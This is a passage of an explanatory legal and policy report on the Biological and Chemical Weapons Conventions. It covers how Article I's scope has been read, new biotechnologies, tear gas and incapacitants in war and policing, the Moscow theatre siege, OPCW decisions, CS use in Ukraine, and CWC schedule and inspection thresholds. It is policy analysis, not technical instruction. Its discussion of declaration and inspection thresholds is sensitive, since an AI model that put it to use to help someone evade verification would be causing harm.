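Pearson's report on a 2001 workshop in Prague quotes the first four declarations and shows how their wording expanded. Governments were reacting to genetic engineering, which was just beginning when they negotiated the treaty. They listed fields such as microbiology and biotechnology but put "inter alia" before the list so that nobody could treat it as complete. Pearson says they were deliberately imprecise.

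The BWC States Parties' *Final Document* (1996) mentions harm to animals and plants, which would put Germany's anthrax campaign clearly inside the ban. It also states that open-air experiments with harmful pathogens or toxins are inconsistent with Article I unless they have a peaceful justification. The BWC States Parties' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) has the most complete wording, covering all natural, artificial and altered agents and toxins, and their components, in a single sentence.

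This method depends on consensus, which is harder to reach than it was. The 2001–02 conference produced no declaration, so the next one after 1996 came ten years later. In 2016 members did agree that Article I applies to all scientific and technological developments, as Duncan (2017), then a British foreign office minister, reported to Parliament. But the BWC States Parties' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that a committee reviewed the convention article by article, held eleven meetings and could not agree. The earlier understandings still stand, and a 2024 United Nations General Assembly text cites four of the review conferences for the ban on use.

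### Bioregulators, gene drives and mirror-image organisms

Bioregulators are substances the body makes to control functions such as breathing and blood pressure. People need them, but the wrong amount could disable or kill. They are not obviously toxins, since everyone carries them in their blood. Pearson argues that the overlap between the treaties has included bioregulators at least since 1996, when members added "components" to their reading of Article I. The 1986 statement seems a better basis for including them, because it covers toxins of an "animal nature" and their synthetic versions, and a human hormone is an animal product. Even if a government rejected both readings, the CWC would still apply, because its only test is whether the substance can do harm through its action on life processes.

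A gene drive is a stretch of genetic material that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, while an ordinary gene passes to about half. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. An attacker might use one against the insects that pollinate an enemy's crops. Bijl and colleagues think the BWC covers hostile uses because gene drives still rely on biological agents.

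The ban probably covers gene drives in insects, but the old dispute over whether insects are biological agents leaves room for doubt. If an insect is not an agent, a government could claim that an insect with an altered genome isn't one either. The better answer is that the engineered genetic material is itself an artificially created biological agent, or a component of one, and the insect is how it spreads. A government could also dispute whether the harm counts, because a drive that removes a pollinator affects plants without infecting them, but nothing in Article I requires infection.

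Mirror-image organisms are still hypothetical. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known living things share one form for their proteins and one for their DNA. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. They believed it was at least a decade away and urged others not to make one.

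If a government made a mirror-image bacterium as a weapon, Article I would apply without much difficulty, because the bacterium would be an artificially created microbe and its reversed chemistry would be irrelevant. Bijl and colleagues reach the same conclusion for hostile uses. But the scientists who warned about such organisms were at least as worried about well-meaning research. A laboratory that built one to produce longer-lasting medicines would have a peaceful purpose, and the convention allows agents that such a purpose justifies.

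Members could respond by agreeing that a mirror-image organism able to live on its own is a "type" that no peaceful purpose justifies. The wording of Article I allows this, but such an agreement would go well beyond the 1996 statement on open-air experiments, which kept an exception for peaceful purposes.

### Microbes that attack materials

Some bacteria corrode steel pipes, and others produce acid that eats into concrete sewers. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) argues that an attacker could engineer such microbes to damage bridges, pipelines or electronics. It mentions a student team at Bielefeld in Germany that set out in 2018 to recover copper from electronic waste with a modified bacterium, and acknowledged that somebody might misuse it against working electronics. Borkar and colleagues think the BWC leaves a gap for these microbes because it focuses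 implicitly on diseases of humans, animals and plants.

Article I of the BWC covers microbial agents without a peaceful justification and doesn't specify what they must harm. Its wording therefore includes a microbe kept to destroy an enemy's fuel supply. The American law that implements the BWC also covers such microbes, since its definition of a biological agent includes microorganisms that cause deterioration of "material of any kind".

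The additional understandings make the matter less clear. In 2011 members declared that Article I covers agents "whether they affect humans, animals or plants". They meant to widen the ban, but a government with a microbe that corrodes steel could now claim that the list is complete and therefore excludes it. The claim is weak, because the same sentence begins by calling the convention "comprehensive in its scope". In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) counts military equipment and supplies among the targets that measures under the convention must cover.

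### Defensive programmes that build the threat

Article I allows members to hold agents for "protective" purposes, which include developing vaccines and detectors. But to test a defence, a laboratory may want the thing it is defending against. The same problem arose under Nixon's 1969 order, which, according to Wampler, limited American work to defence but did not rule out studying offensive uses where that was necessary to develop defensive measures.

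In September 2001 the *New York Times* journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret American projects, also described in their book *Germs*. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had built a small production plant from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and had used it to make harmless microbes. The Pentagon was also planning to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

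The government maintained that all three projects complied with the BWC because their purpose was defensive. According to the journalists, some officials in the Clinton administration had been less sure that the bomb complied, and others had feared that foreign governments would take the work for a secret weapons programme.

The treaty's text applies differently to the three projects. The anthrax strain is an agent, so the exception for protective purposes covers it, provided the laboratory makes no more than its vaccine tests need. The plant made only harmless microbes, and its equipment had ordinary commercial uses. The bomb is the hardest to defend because the second paragraph of Article I bans weapons "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and the exception appears only in the first paragraph.

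A defender of the project could answer that the CIA designed its copy for testing and had no hostile purpose, but the Soviet engineers who designed the original certainly had one. If good motives exempted a builder from the ban, any government could make germ bombs and call them research models, an explanation American officials would probably not accept from Iraq.

Secrecy makes all of this worse. Wampler describes how a defensive programme that left room for offensive studies, along with the CIA's forbidden stock, led Soviet officials to suspect that the United States had never given up its weapons. That suspicion may have helped motivate the Soviet Union's own illegal programme. Borkar and colleagues see a similar cycle today, because the tools for defending against a newly designed pathogen are also the tools for making one. Other governments have much more reason to believe that work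 is defensive if the people doing it disclose it themselves, although openness can't settle whether a particular experiment is lawful.

### The fight over lists and definitions

From 1995 to 2001, the Ad Hoc Group, a forum open to all BWC members, held talks on a verification protocol that might have settled some of these questions. UN negotiators put square brackets around text they have not agreed on. In a 1999 document from the group, even the headings "Definitions", "Lists and criteria", "Equipment" and "Thresholds" are in brackets, and all four are still bracketed in a draft from 2000.

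Russia, the leading advocate of definitions, wanted the protocol to define terms such as "biological weapon", list the agents of concern and set threshold quantities. It argued that inspectors need objective criteria. If an inspector finds a freezer full of bacteria and there is no agreed standard to judge it by, a finding of guilt may amount to little more than one government's opinion of another.

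Britain, the United States and other Western governments replied that Article I already set the standard and that the protocol should not rewrite it. If negotiators listed the forbidden agents, a violator could claim that any other agent was allowed. A threshold would similarly let a violator claim that small stocks were allowed. They were willing, however, to accept a list for deciding which laboratories had to file declarations.

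Russia was right that inspectors need benchmarks, but benchmarks do not have to determine what is illegal, as the CWC's Schedules had already shown. Russia's case was also weaker because the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret biological weapons programme while a member of the BWC.

This dispute overlapped with others. A bracketed clause in one draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group would have banned the use of "pests and vectors" in war, largely resolving the disagreement over insects. The next clause required agreements on transfers of sensitive technology, which many developing countries had long sought. Members also disagreed about defensive work. Another of the group's drafts would have made each state declare its biological defence facilities every year, but the word "all" before "facilities" was in brackets.

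The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. According to Wampler's summary, the Bush administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared for confidential business information and its own defensive research, rather than objecting to the definitions. The press reports on the three secret projects did not appear until weeks later.

Advances in biology have since further weakened the case for a fixed list, because a list of known pathogens cannot cover an organism that nobody has made before. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes traditional approaches based on pathogen watchlists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate.

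### Whether to widen the definition

Borkar and colleagues want members to redefine a biological agent as one that may harm humans, animals, plants or "inanimate entities", including physical materials and information infrastructure. They also want to add "digital systems" and "computer code" to the weapons and equipment that Article I prohibits. They worry that someone could hack a company that makes DNA to order and change a harmless sequence into one for a toxin. They also worry about attacks that cut off medical supplies, and cite the NotPetya malware, which interrupted vaccine production at the drug company Merck in 2017 and did over $1.3 billion in damage.

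Bijl and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They think the existing definition already covers new technologies because it depends on purpose. A longer definition would also not address their main concern, the lack of verification.

Most of the proposed additions are unnecessary. Article I already covers corrosive microbes, and it covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", including one from a hacked DNA company. The new wording might even narrow the ban, because it would require that an agent "may cause harm". Article I has no such condition, so a government cannot currently avoid the ban by claiming that nobody has shown its new organism to be dangerous.

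The part about medical supplies would extend the ban to weapons designed to "disrupt the production or application of a critical biological commodity". This extension is questionable because it would cover attacks that use no germ or toxin, such as malware that shuts down a vaccine factory. Such an attack could cause many deaths, but if the malware counted as a biological weapon, a missile built to destroy the factory might too. Other rules, including the laws of war, already deal with attacks on medical facilities.

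Borkar and colleagues do have a good argument for stating some of this explicitly. Governments dispute what the convention covers, as they did over insects, and an express statement about materials would deprive a violator of an excuse. An additional understanding would be the simplest way to make that statement. A formal amendment would be much worse, because it binds only the states that accept it, as NTI explains, so members could end up with two definitions.

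Even proposing an additional understanding on corrosive microbes carries a risk, because a single government could block it and later cite the failure as evidence that the convention never covered such microbes. Supporters would therefore do well to present any new wording as a restatement of what Article I already means. The next opportunity is the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

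## Tear gas, incapacitating drugs and herbicides

Governments have argued for over a century about whether the ban on chemical weapons covers chemicals that usually disable people or damage plants without killing anyone. Police use tear gas on crowds, and armies have used it in battle alongside guns. Russia pumped a powerful sedative into a theatre to end a hostage crisis, and the United States sprayed herbicides in Vietnam. Governments that wanted to use these chemicals have usually interpreted the treaties narrowly.

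### "Other gases" or "similar" ones

The argument starts with the Geneva Protocol, whose English text condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". Zanders notes that this paragraph repeats a condemnation from earlier treaties and defines what governments then understood a chemical weapon to be. Tear gas is plainly an "other" gas, even if it may not be poisonous in the everyday sense.

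The French version, *Protocole concernant la prohibition d'emploi à la guerre de gaz asphyxiants* (1925), uses "similaires" where the English has "other". A government could therefore argue that the ban covers only gases similar to the asphyxiating and toxic ones, and that tear gas is too mild to count. Both texts are equally authentic, so neither overrides the other. Even the French wording doesn't clearly favour this narrow reading, because "toxiques" can describe any chemical that works by its effect on the body, including an irritant.

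Britain took the broad view early. According to Hansard's *Poison Gas* (1930), the government told Parliament in February 1930 that the Protocol prohibited tear gases. That November it asked the other governments preparing the League of Nations' disarmament conference whether they agreed. *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), a memorandum in Matthew Meselson's archive, records that eleven did, including France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union. The only other government to comment, the United States, wanted more time to study the question.

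American officers then sat on the conference's special committee on chemical warfare, which in 1932 unanimously included tear-producing substances in its proposed ban. Later that year the committee repeated that the wartime rules should not treat tear gas separately, but recommended letting governments make it for their police. The American delegate, Wilson, told the conference in January 1933 that there was "no question of its use in time of war". His government wanted to keep it only for local policing. The conference collapsed before it could write this arrangement into a treaty, but the CWC adopted a very similar one sixty years later.

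### Vietnam and the vote of 1969

The United States and its allies used tear gas and herbicides in the Vietnam War. Their opponents used small quantities of tear gas, according to the American government paper *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969). In 1966 Hungary complained at the United Nations that the American use violated the Geneva Protocol. The United States had not ratified the Protocol but had long accepted its ban on first use. It replied that the ban did not apply to herbicides or nontoxic gases, according to a history of the Protocol on NTI's website.

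Three years later, twenty-one countries proposed a resolution to settle the matter, the UN General Assembly's *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969). It passed on 16 December by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

In the resolution, the UN General Assembly declared that international law prohibits the use in international armed conflicts of chemicals that armies might use for "their direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". This wording covered herbicides because it included plants, and tear gas because it did not require the toxic effects to be lethal.

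The American delegation rejected this reading of the Protocol and also argued that the General Assembly should not use resolutions to interpret treaties. The second argument was better, because such resolutions are not binding. Britain likewise maintained that only the Protocol's members could interpret it. The resolution could still serve as evidence of what most governments believed the law was, but it claimed to state "generally recognized" rules, and 39 states declined to vote for it. Of the twelve governments that in 1930 had considered tear gas prohibited, seven abstained, including Britain, France and Japan.

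Some governments retreated from the view that the Geneva Protocol covered all tear gas. In 1970 the British foreign secretary told Parliament that the Protocol covered tear gas in general but not CS, the type the Americans were using in Vietnam, because CS, unlike the older gases, was not harmful to people. Japan's foreign minister argued the same year that the Protocol covered neither tear gas nor herbicides.

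The British distinction was weak because it was based only on the gas's own effects. An army can use tear gas to force people out of shelter and then shoot them, so a gas that rarely kills can still contribute directly to deaths. Soldiers under attack may also mistake tear gas for something worse and reply with lethal gas, and the resolution cited escalation as a reason for the ban. Police, by contrast, can disperse or arrest the people whom tear gas forces out.

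President Nixon promised in November 1969 that the United States would not be the first to use incapacitating chemicals in war, extending an older promise about lethal ones. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) confirms that the promise left out riot control agents and herbicides. When Nixon asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol on the understanding that it left them out too, the Foreign Relations Committee refused and also held up the BWC.

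The deadlock lasted until 1974, when the Ford administration agreed to give up most wartime uses of both kinds of chemical as a matter of national policy. In return, the committee agreed not to contradict the administration's reading of the Protocol. Fred Iklé, who headed the government's arms control agency, acknowledged that a later president could legally widen the permitted uses, but he thought the political consequences would make that very unlikely. The Senate then approved both treaties unanimously.

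The resulting order, the White House's *Renunciation of Certain Uses in War of Chemical Herbicides* (1975), allows American forces to clear vegetation in and immediately around their own bases. They may be the first to use riot control agents in a war only in "defensive military modes to save lives", such as controlling rioting prisoners of war, rescuing downed aircrews and protecting convoys behind the front from terrorists. The order also requires the president's advance approval for any use of herbicides or riot control agents in war.

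### The compromise of 1993

The CWC's negotiators settled the dispute over tear gas by separating war from policing. Under Article I(5), members promise not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare, so a soldier may not throw a CS grenade into an enemy trench. Article II(9)(d) permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", which allows a police officer to throw the same grenade at a violent crowd.

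Article II(7) defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects" in people, which disappear soon after exposure ends. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, an international law article on riot control agents and expanding bullets, describes the wartime ban on these agents as widely accepted customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The 1969 resolution covered only international conflicts.

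The treaty doesn't define "method of warfare", which makes some of the exceptions in the 1975 American order hard to classify. Using tear gas to stop a riot in a prison camp is close to ordinary policing. Using it on enemy soldiers to rescue a downed pilot is much harder to distinguish from warfare, even though the purpose is to save a life.

Herbicides appear only in the CWC's preamble, which recognises that other agreements and principles of international law already prohibit their use as a method of warfare. The preamble helps interpret the treaty but does not create a separate duty, and it refers back to the law that governments had disputed over Vietnam.

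The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical covers only some herbicides, because it includes harm to humans and animals but not to plants. An army that sprayed a weedkiller that can also poison people would need a permitted purpose. Destroying an enemy's forest is not a peaceful purpose, but the army could claim that its plan did not depend on the chemical's toxicity to people. BWC members agree that their treaty covers agents that affect plants, so a state that breeds a fungus to ruin an enemy's crops violates it. If the state did the same damage with a herbicide, lawyers would disagree about whether the CWC's preamble prohibits it.

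Smoke and incendiary weapons fall outside the ban because they normally work by hiding troops or burning targets, not by poisoning people. Britain gave this reason for excluding smoke screens in 1930, and the American policy paper of 1969 also left smoke, flame and incendiary agents out of both chemical and biological warfare. The distinction was less settled in 1932, when the League's disarmament conference resolved to prohibit incendiary warfare along with chemical and bacterial warfare. A separate protocol of 1980 now restricts incendiary weapons, mainly to protect civilians. The exclusion still depends on purpose, so soldiers who pumped toxic smoke into a tunnel to poison the people inside would be using a chemical weapon.

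### The Moscow theatre siege

The 1993 compromise left open whether police may use chemicals stronger than tear gas. Article II(9)(d) permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that law enforcement is the wider category. Lethal injection, which some countries use to execute prisoners, supports this reading because it enforces the law with a toxic chemical outside riot control. But the treaty defines only one group of chemicals for police use, riot control agents, and requires their effects to pass quickly. That careful definition would seem to serve little purpose if police could use any drug.

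On 26 October 2002, Russian special forces released a secret chemical into a Moscow theatre where armed Chechen separatists were holding about 900 hostages. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, write that it probably consisted of derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid anaesthetic. The drug sedated the people inside, and the troops stormed the theatre and shot all the separatists. The chemical killed more than 120 of the hostages and left many others with lasting health problems.

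The chemical was not a riot control agent, because it did far more than cause brief irritation. It was a toxic chemical, so its legality depended on the purpose and on whether the type and quantity suited that purpose. Freeing hostages in a country's own capital looks like law enforcement, but the captors belonged to one side in an armed conflict. If the operation was part of that conflict, the ban on using such chemicals in war would have applied without exception.

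Even if the operation was law enforcement, the type and quantity of the drug are difficult to defend, although Russia could argue that an assault without it might have killed more people. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose and monitors their breathing, whereas the special forces released the drug to hundreds of people of different ages and states of health, at different distances from the source. To disable the captors quickly, they needed enough to affect everyone, which was bound to be too much for some. Crowley and Dando quote the British Medical Association's judgement that a drug able to incapacitate people without risk of death in such situations "does not exist and is unlikely to in the foreseeable future".

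The shooting of the separatists raises the same problem as the use of tear gas in Vietnam. A chemical that leaves people helpless makes them easier to kill by other means. Crowley and Dando list this among the dangers of such weapons. They also worry that a government could develop drugs for its anti-terrorist police as a cover for a military programme.

### The decision of 2021

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort within the OPCW to close this gap. Russia objected in 2018 that the CWC did not regulate the use of such drugs as aerosols for law enforcement. In 2020 it proposed that members first agree on definitions and then amend the treaty, according to slides by Dando (2020).

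The supporters instead chose a decision by the annual conference of CWC members, and 52 states sponsored it. The operative sentence of the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) says that using these chemicals as an aerosol "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". An aerosol is a cloud of fine droplets or particles that people breathe in. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord.

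The decision relied on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose reasoning the OPCW (2021) summarised when it announced the result. Drugs such as fentanyl can be safe under medical supervision but have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The board attributed this to the uneven spread of the aerosol, differences between people and the need for the drug to act fast. All three applied in the Moscow theatre. The board also concluded that these drugs do not meet the definition of a riot control agent.

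Members adopted the decision on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe as the opponents. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among the abstainers. The State of Palestine (2021) said it abstained on principle and did not object to efforts to prohibit the use of the drugs.

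The opponents' main objection was legal. In China, Iran, Russia and Syria's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), the four governments argued that the CWC lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement, provided that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the purpose. They regarded the decision as an amendment in disguise, beyond the conference's powers and without legal effect. (Syria did not vote, because members had suspended its voting rights that April.)

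Requiring an amendment to the treaty's articles would have given Russia a veto, because a single vote against a proposed amendment defeats it. An ordinary decision needs only two-thirds of the votes cast for and against. Supporters could also reply that they had only applied the existing test of type and quantity to one way of using one group of drugs, without adding a new rule.

That reply is persuasive for fentanyl released into a crowded building, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about procedure, because a shared interpretation of a treaty requires its members' agreement. The BWC's additional understandings rest on consensus, whereas fewer than half of the CWC's 193 members voted for the 2021 decision, and some of the states most concerned openly rejected it. Its opponents will probably continue to deny that it binds them.

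Iran (2021) had set out the technical objections in March, when the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the decision. It objected that nobody had defined "central nervous system-acting chemicals", a phrase that covers a wide range of medicines with very different safety margins. Iran contended that some sedatives are less toxic than CS, which police are allowed to use, and that if an effect on the nervous system were enough, the decision might even cover some riot control agents.

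Iran was right that the term is vague, and Crowley and Dando, who support the decision, make the same criticism. The comparison with CS is less convincing, because a drug's safety in a clinic is a poor guide to its effects when police spread it through a hall. A drug that leaves people unconscious can block their airways or keep them from escaping. Iran's concern for ordinary medicine is also misplaced. The decision expressly leaves other permitted purposes alone, so hospitals may go on using all of these drugs.

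Crowley and Dando find further gaps in the decision. It covers aerosols but not gases, and it does not address drugs that police might deliver with a dart or chemicals that disable people by acting on some other part of the body. The older argument over the words "law enforcement" continues for all of these.

They also worry that the decision may not cover an ordinary air blower, because it refers to devices "specifically designed" to cause harm. This matters less than they suggest, because under the CWC a toxic chemical can be a weapon on its own. If police have no lawful purpose for spraying the drug, using an ordinary blower does not make it lawful.

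### CS gas on Ukraine's front line

The most serious recent test of the wartime ban on tear gas has been in Ukraine. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a dark splatter beside it. The samples came from a front-line trench after an incident on 20 September near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW was satisfied that Ukraine had kept a proper record of who handled them, but its report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical, as The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons watchdog says banned gas found in Ukraine samples* (2024) noted.

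In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) published results from nine more samples collected near dugouts on the front. Every grenade contained CS, related compounds or its breakdown products. The soil and vegetation where the grenades first lay also contained CS or its breakdown products, which suggests that at least some of the gas escaped there. In June the OPCW published a third report, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), in response to another Ukrainian request for help with samples and documents.

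The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* describes the three reports as confirming "multiple violations". This is a reasonable description of how the gas was used, because a CS attack in a front-line trench is not riot control and has no other obvious lawful explanation. But it does not mean the OPCW had found Russia responsible. Identifying the chemical in a grenade does not alone show who threw it, and Britain itself was urging the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators.

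Ukraine ran its own investigation of the Illinka attack, with help from the OPCW, and concluded that Russian troops were responsible. The OPCW published the findings in November 2026 at Ukraine's request, according to the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform (*ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*). *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW considered Ukraine's handling of the evidence to have met its standards. That gives the 79-page report more weight than an ordinary accusation, but its conclusion about who was responsible still comes from one side in the war.

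Ukraine counts far more such incidents, more than 14,000 according to UNN's *Україна передала країнам-учасницям Конвенції результати розслідування застосування рф хімічних боєприпасів* (2026). The OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from only a few of them. Britain and the United States have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent listed in the CWC's Schedules.

*Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that, at the OPCW's annual conference in late November, more than thirty countries demanded an end to the use in Ukraine of "any toxic chemicals and of riot control agents as a method of warfare". Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026), from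 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reports that he also accused Ukrainian forces of using toxic chemicals themselves. The United States openly defended the use of tear gas in war in 1969, but neither of Tarabrin's replies depends on tear gas being a lawful weapon.

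## The lists of chemicals that are declared and inspected

The CWC's three Schedules narrow down which of the world's thousands of chemical plants inspectors visit. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the Schedules "identify chemicals for the application of verification measures". They do not define a chemical weapon, but a chemical's place on them determines how much a government must report about it and when inspectors can visit.

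### What puts a chemical on each Schedule

The treaty sorts chemicals into Schedules by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them. Each Schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A chemical may belong there because a state has developed or used it as a weapon, because it closely resembles a chemical already on the schedule, or because it is the last ingredient in making one. Sarin, VX and mustard gas are on Schedule 1. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a lethal gas from the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

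Under the annex, governments should take these criteria "into account", so they are more like factors to weigh than a test to pass. Chlorine, for example, fits the description of a Schedule 3 chemical well, but the negotiators left it off the schedule.

The quantities that matter differ enormously between the lists.

| Category | Governments declare a site that handles more than (per year) | Inspectors may visit above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
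|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount for protection; about 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared facility | Depends on the facility | Depends on the facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

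The treaty also limits each country's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals to 1 tonne at any time, and its acquisitions to 1 tonne a year, according to the text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. A country may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, so ordinary industrial use is not allowed. One tonne is plenty for testing gas masks but very little for an army, considering that the stockpiles members declared under the CWC came to more than 72,000 tonnes.

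Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility", and the treaty limits the size of its reaction vessels. A country may approve one other site to make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and others to make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare that production.

### A factory that crosses the threshold

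Suppose a factory that makes printing ink uses 800 kg a year of a precursor from part B of Schedule 2. The declaration threshold for that part is 1 tonne, so nobody has to declare the site. Then the company wins a large contract and expects to use 12 tonnes next year.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets out the rules for declaring work with these chemicals. A company covered by the rules reports its plans for the coming year to a national authority, and the government must declare them to the OPCW at least 60 days before that year begins, by early November. If the company adds work later, for example because a contract arrives in December, the government must declare it at least five days before the work starts. The declaration lists the plant's owner, address and capacity, the amount of the chemical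 the company expects to use, and its purpose. The government must then declare what the company actually did within 90 days of the end of the year.

Because 12 tonnes is also above the 10-tonne inspection threshold, the OPCW will inspect the factory. The NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* tell Indian companies to expect the first inspection within a year of the initial declaration. The OPCW picks the date so that nobody can predict it and gives at least 48 hours' notice.

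The inspectors may stay up to four days. They can look at the delivery area, the pipes into and out of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste. They take samples to check for undeclared chemicals from the Schedules, especially Schedule 1, and read the company's records to check that the quantities match. If the company bought 12 tonnes and its ink accounts for only 9, it will have to explain the other 3. Afterwards the government and the OPCW normally sign an agreement on how later inspections will work. The site can receive no more than two of these inspections a year.

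If the contract ends and the factory goes back to 800 kg, its duties continue for another three years, because the Schedule 2 threshold applies to the previous three calendar years as well as the coming one.

A factory that used 5 tonnes would have to file declarations but would not get a routine inspection. The Schedule 2 inspection levels are ten times the declaration levels, according to UK government guidance (2025). If the ink needed a Schedule 3 chemical instead, the factory could use any amount without declaring the site, because only producers have to declare their sites, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

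A company that keeps 900 kg of the precursor for a weapons programme is under the threshold and still breaking the law.

### Plants that make nothing on the lists

The CWC has a fourth category, for plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, which are broadly compounds of carbon. Equipment that makes pesticides or drugs can often make other things too, so inspecting only plants with listed chemicals would miss many of the factories best able to switch to weapons. The production threshold for this category is lower for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because many chemical weapons contain at least one of these elements.

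According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, inspectors at these plants mainly check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Chlorine contains no carbon, so even a very large chlorine plant falls outside this category.

Software chooses the sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what the OPCW knows about each plant. The treaty limits a country's yearly inspections of Schedule 3 plants and unlisted organic plants combined to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could get eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 could get 20, so each site there would be inspected, on average, no more than once every fifty years.

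Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes inspections as a way to build confidence and deter violations. A one-in-fifty chance of inspection in a given year is not much of a deterrent on its own, although a violator can't know when an inspection will come. The OPCW also hasn't kept up its earlier pace of inspections. In March 2026, the British ambassador Rampling called for "restoring 241 industry inspections" in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

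The lists also affect which chemicals inspectors can identify on site. Their instruments compare a sample with a library of known chemicals, and the OPCW (2025) restated in a decision that inspectors may use the data on unlisted chemicals only if the inspected state agrees. In November, the OPCW (2025) reported that its experts were reviewing about 350 sets of data on unlisted chemicals that it had not yet sent to its Executive Council for approval. Many of the unlisted chemicals in the library help inspectors find listed ones. The OPCW (2026) describes categories that include breakdown products of listed chemicals and harmless substances that might be confused with them.

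### One chemical or a whole family

Some entries on the Schedules name a single chemical, such as phosgene, while others describe a family. A family entry fixes one part of the molecule and gives the range of pieces that may fill each of the other positions. An entry with three such positions and ten possible pieces for each would cover 1,000 chemicals, even if chemists had only ever made thirty of them. Under the annex, every possible combination counts as listed unless the entry explicitly exempts it.

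The Schedules have fewer than fifty entries, but members had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. Some entries cover whole families of chemicals, including many that members have not declared and many that nobody has made.

Negotiators wrote family entries because a weapons chemist could otherwise slightly change a listed agent and get an unlisted one that was just as deadly. A broad entry may also include chemicals that would be useless as weapons, and the companies that make them have to declare them. One family in Schedule 2 is defined by a single chemical feature, whatever the rest of the molecule looks like. Such breadth is tolerable in Schedule 2, where the main burden is paperwork. It would be a more serious problem in Schedule 1, where industrial use is forbidden, so governments have to be more careful about how broadly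 they define families there.

### Why the Novichok agents were missing

For more than twenty years after the CWC came into force, nobody changed the Schedules. The first change concerned the Novichok agents, several families of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed in secret from the 1970s. ("Novichok" is Russian for "newcomer".)

Western governments knew about the programme by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says they did not try to add the agents to the treaty because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing others' attention to a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the chemical structures in a book in the late 2000s, but the agents stayed off the lists for another decade.

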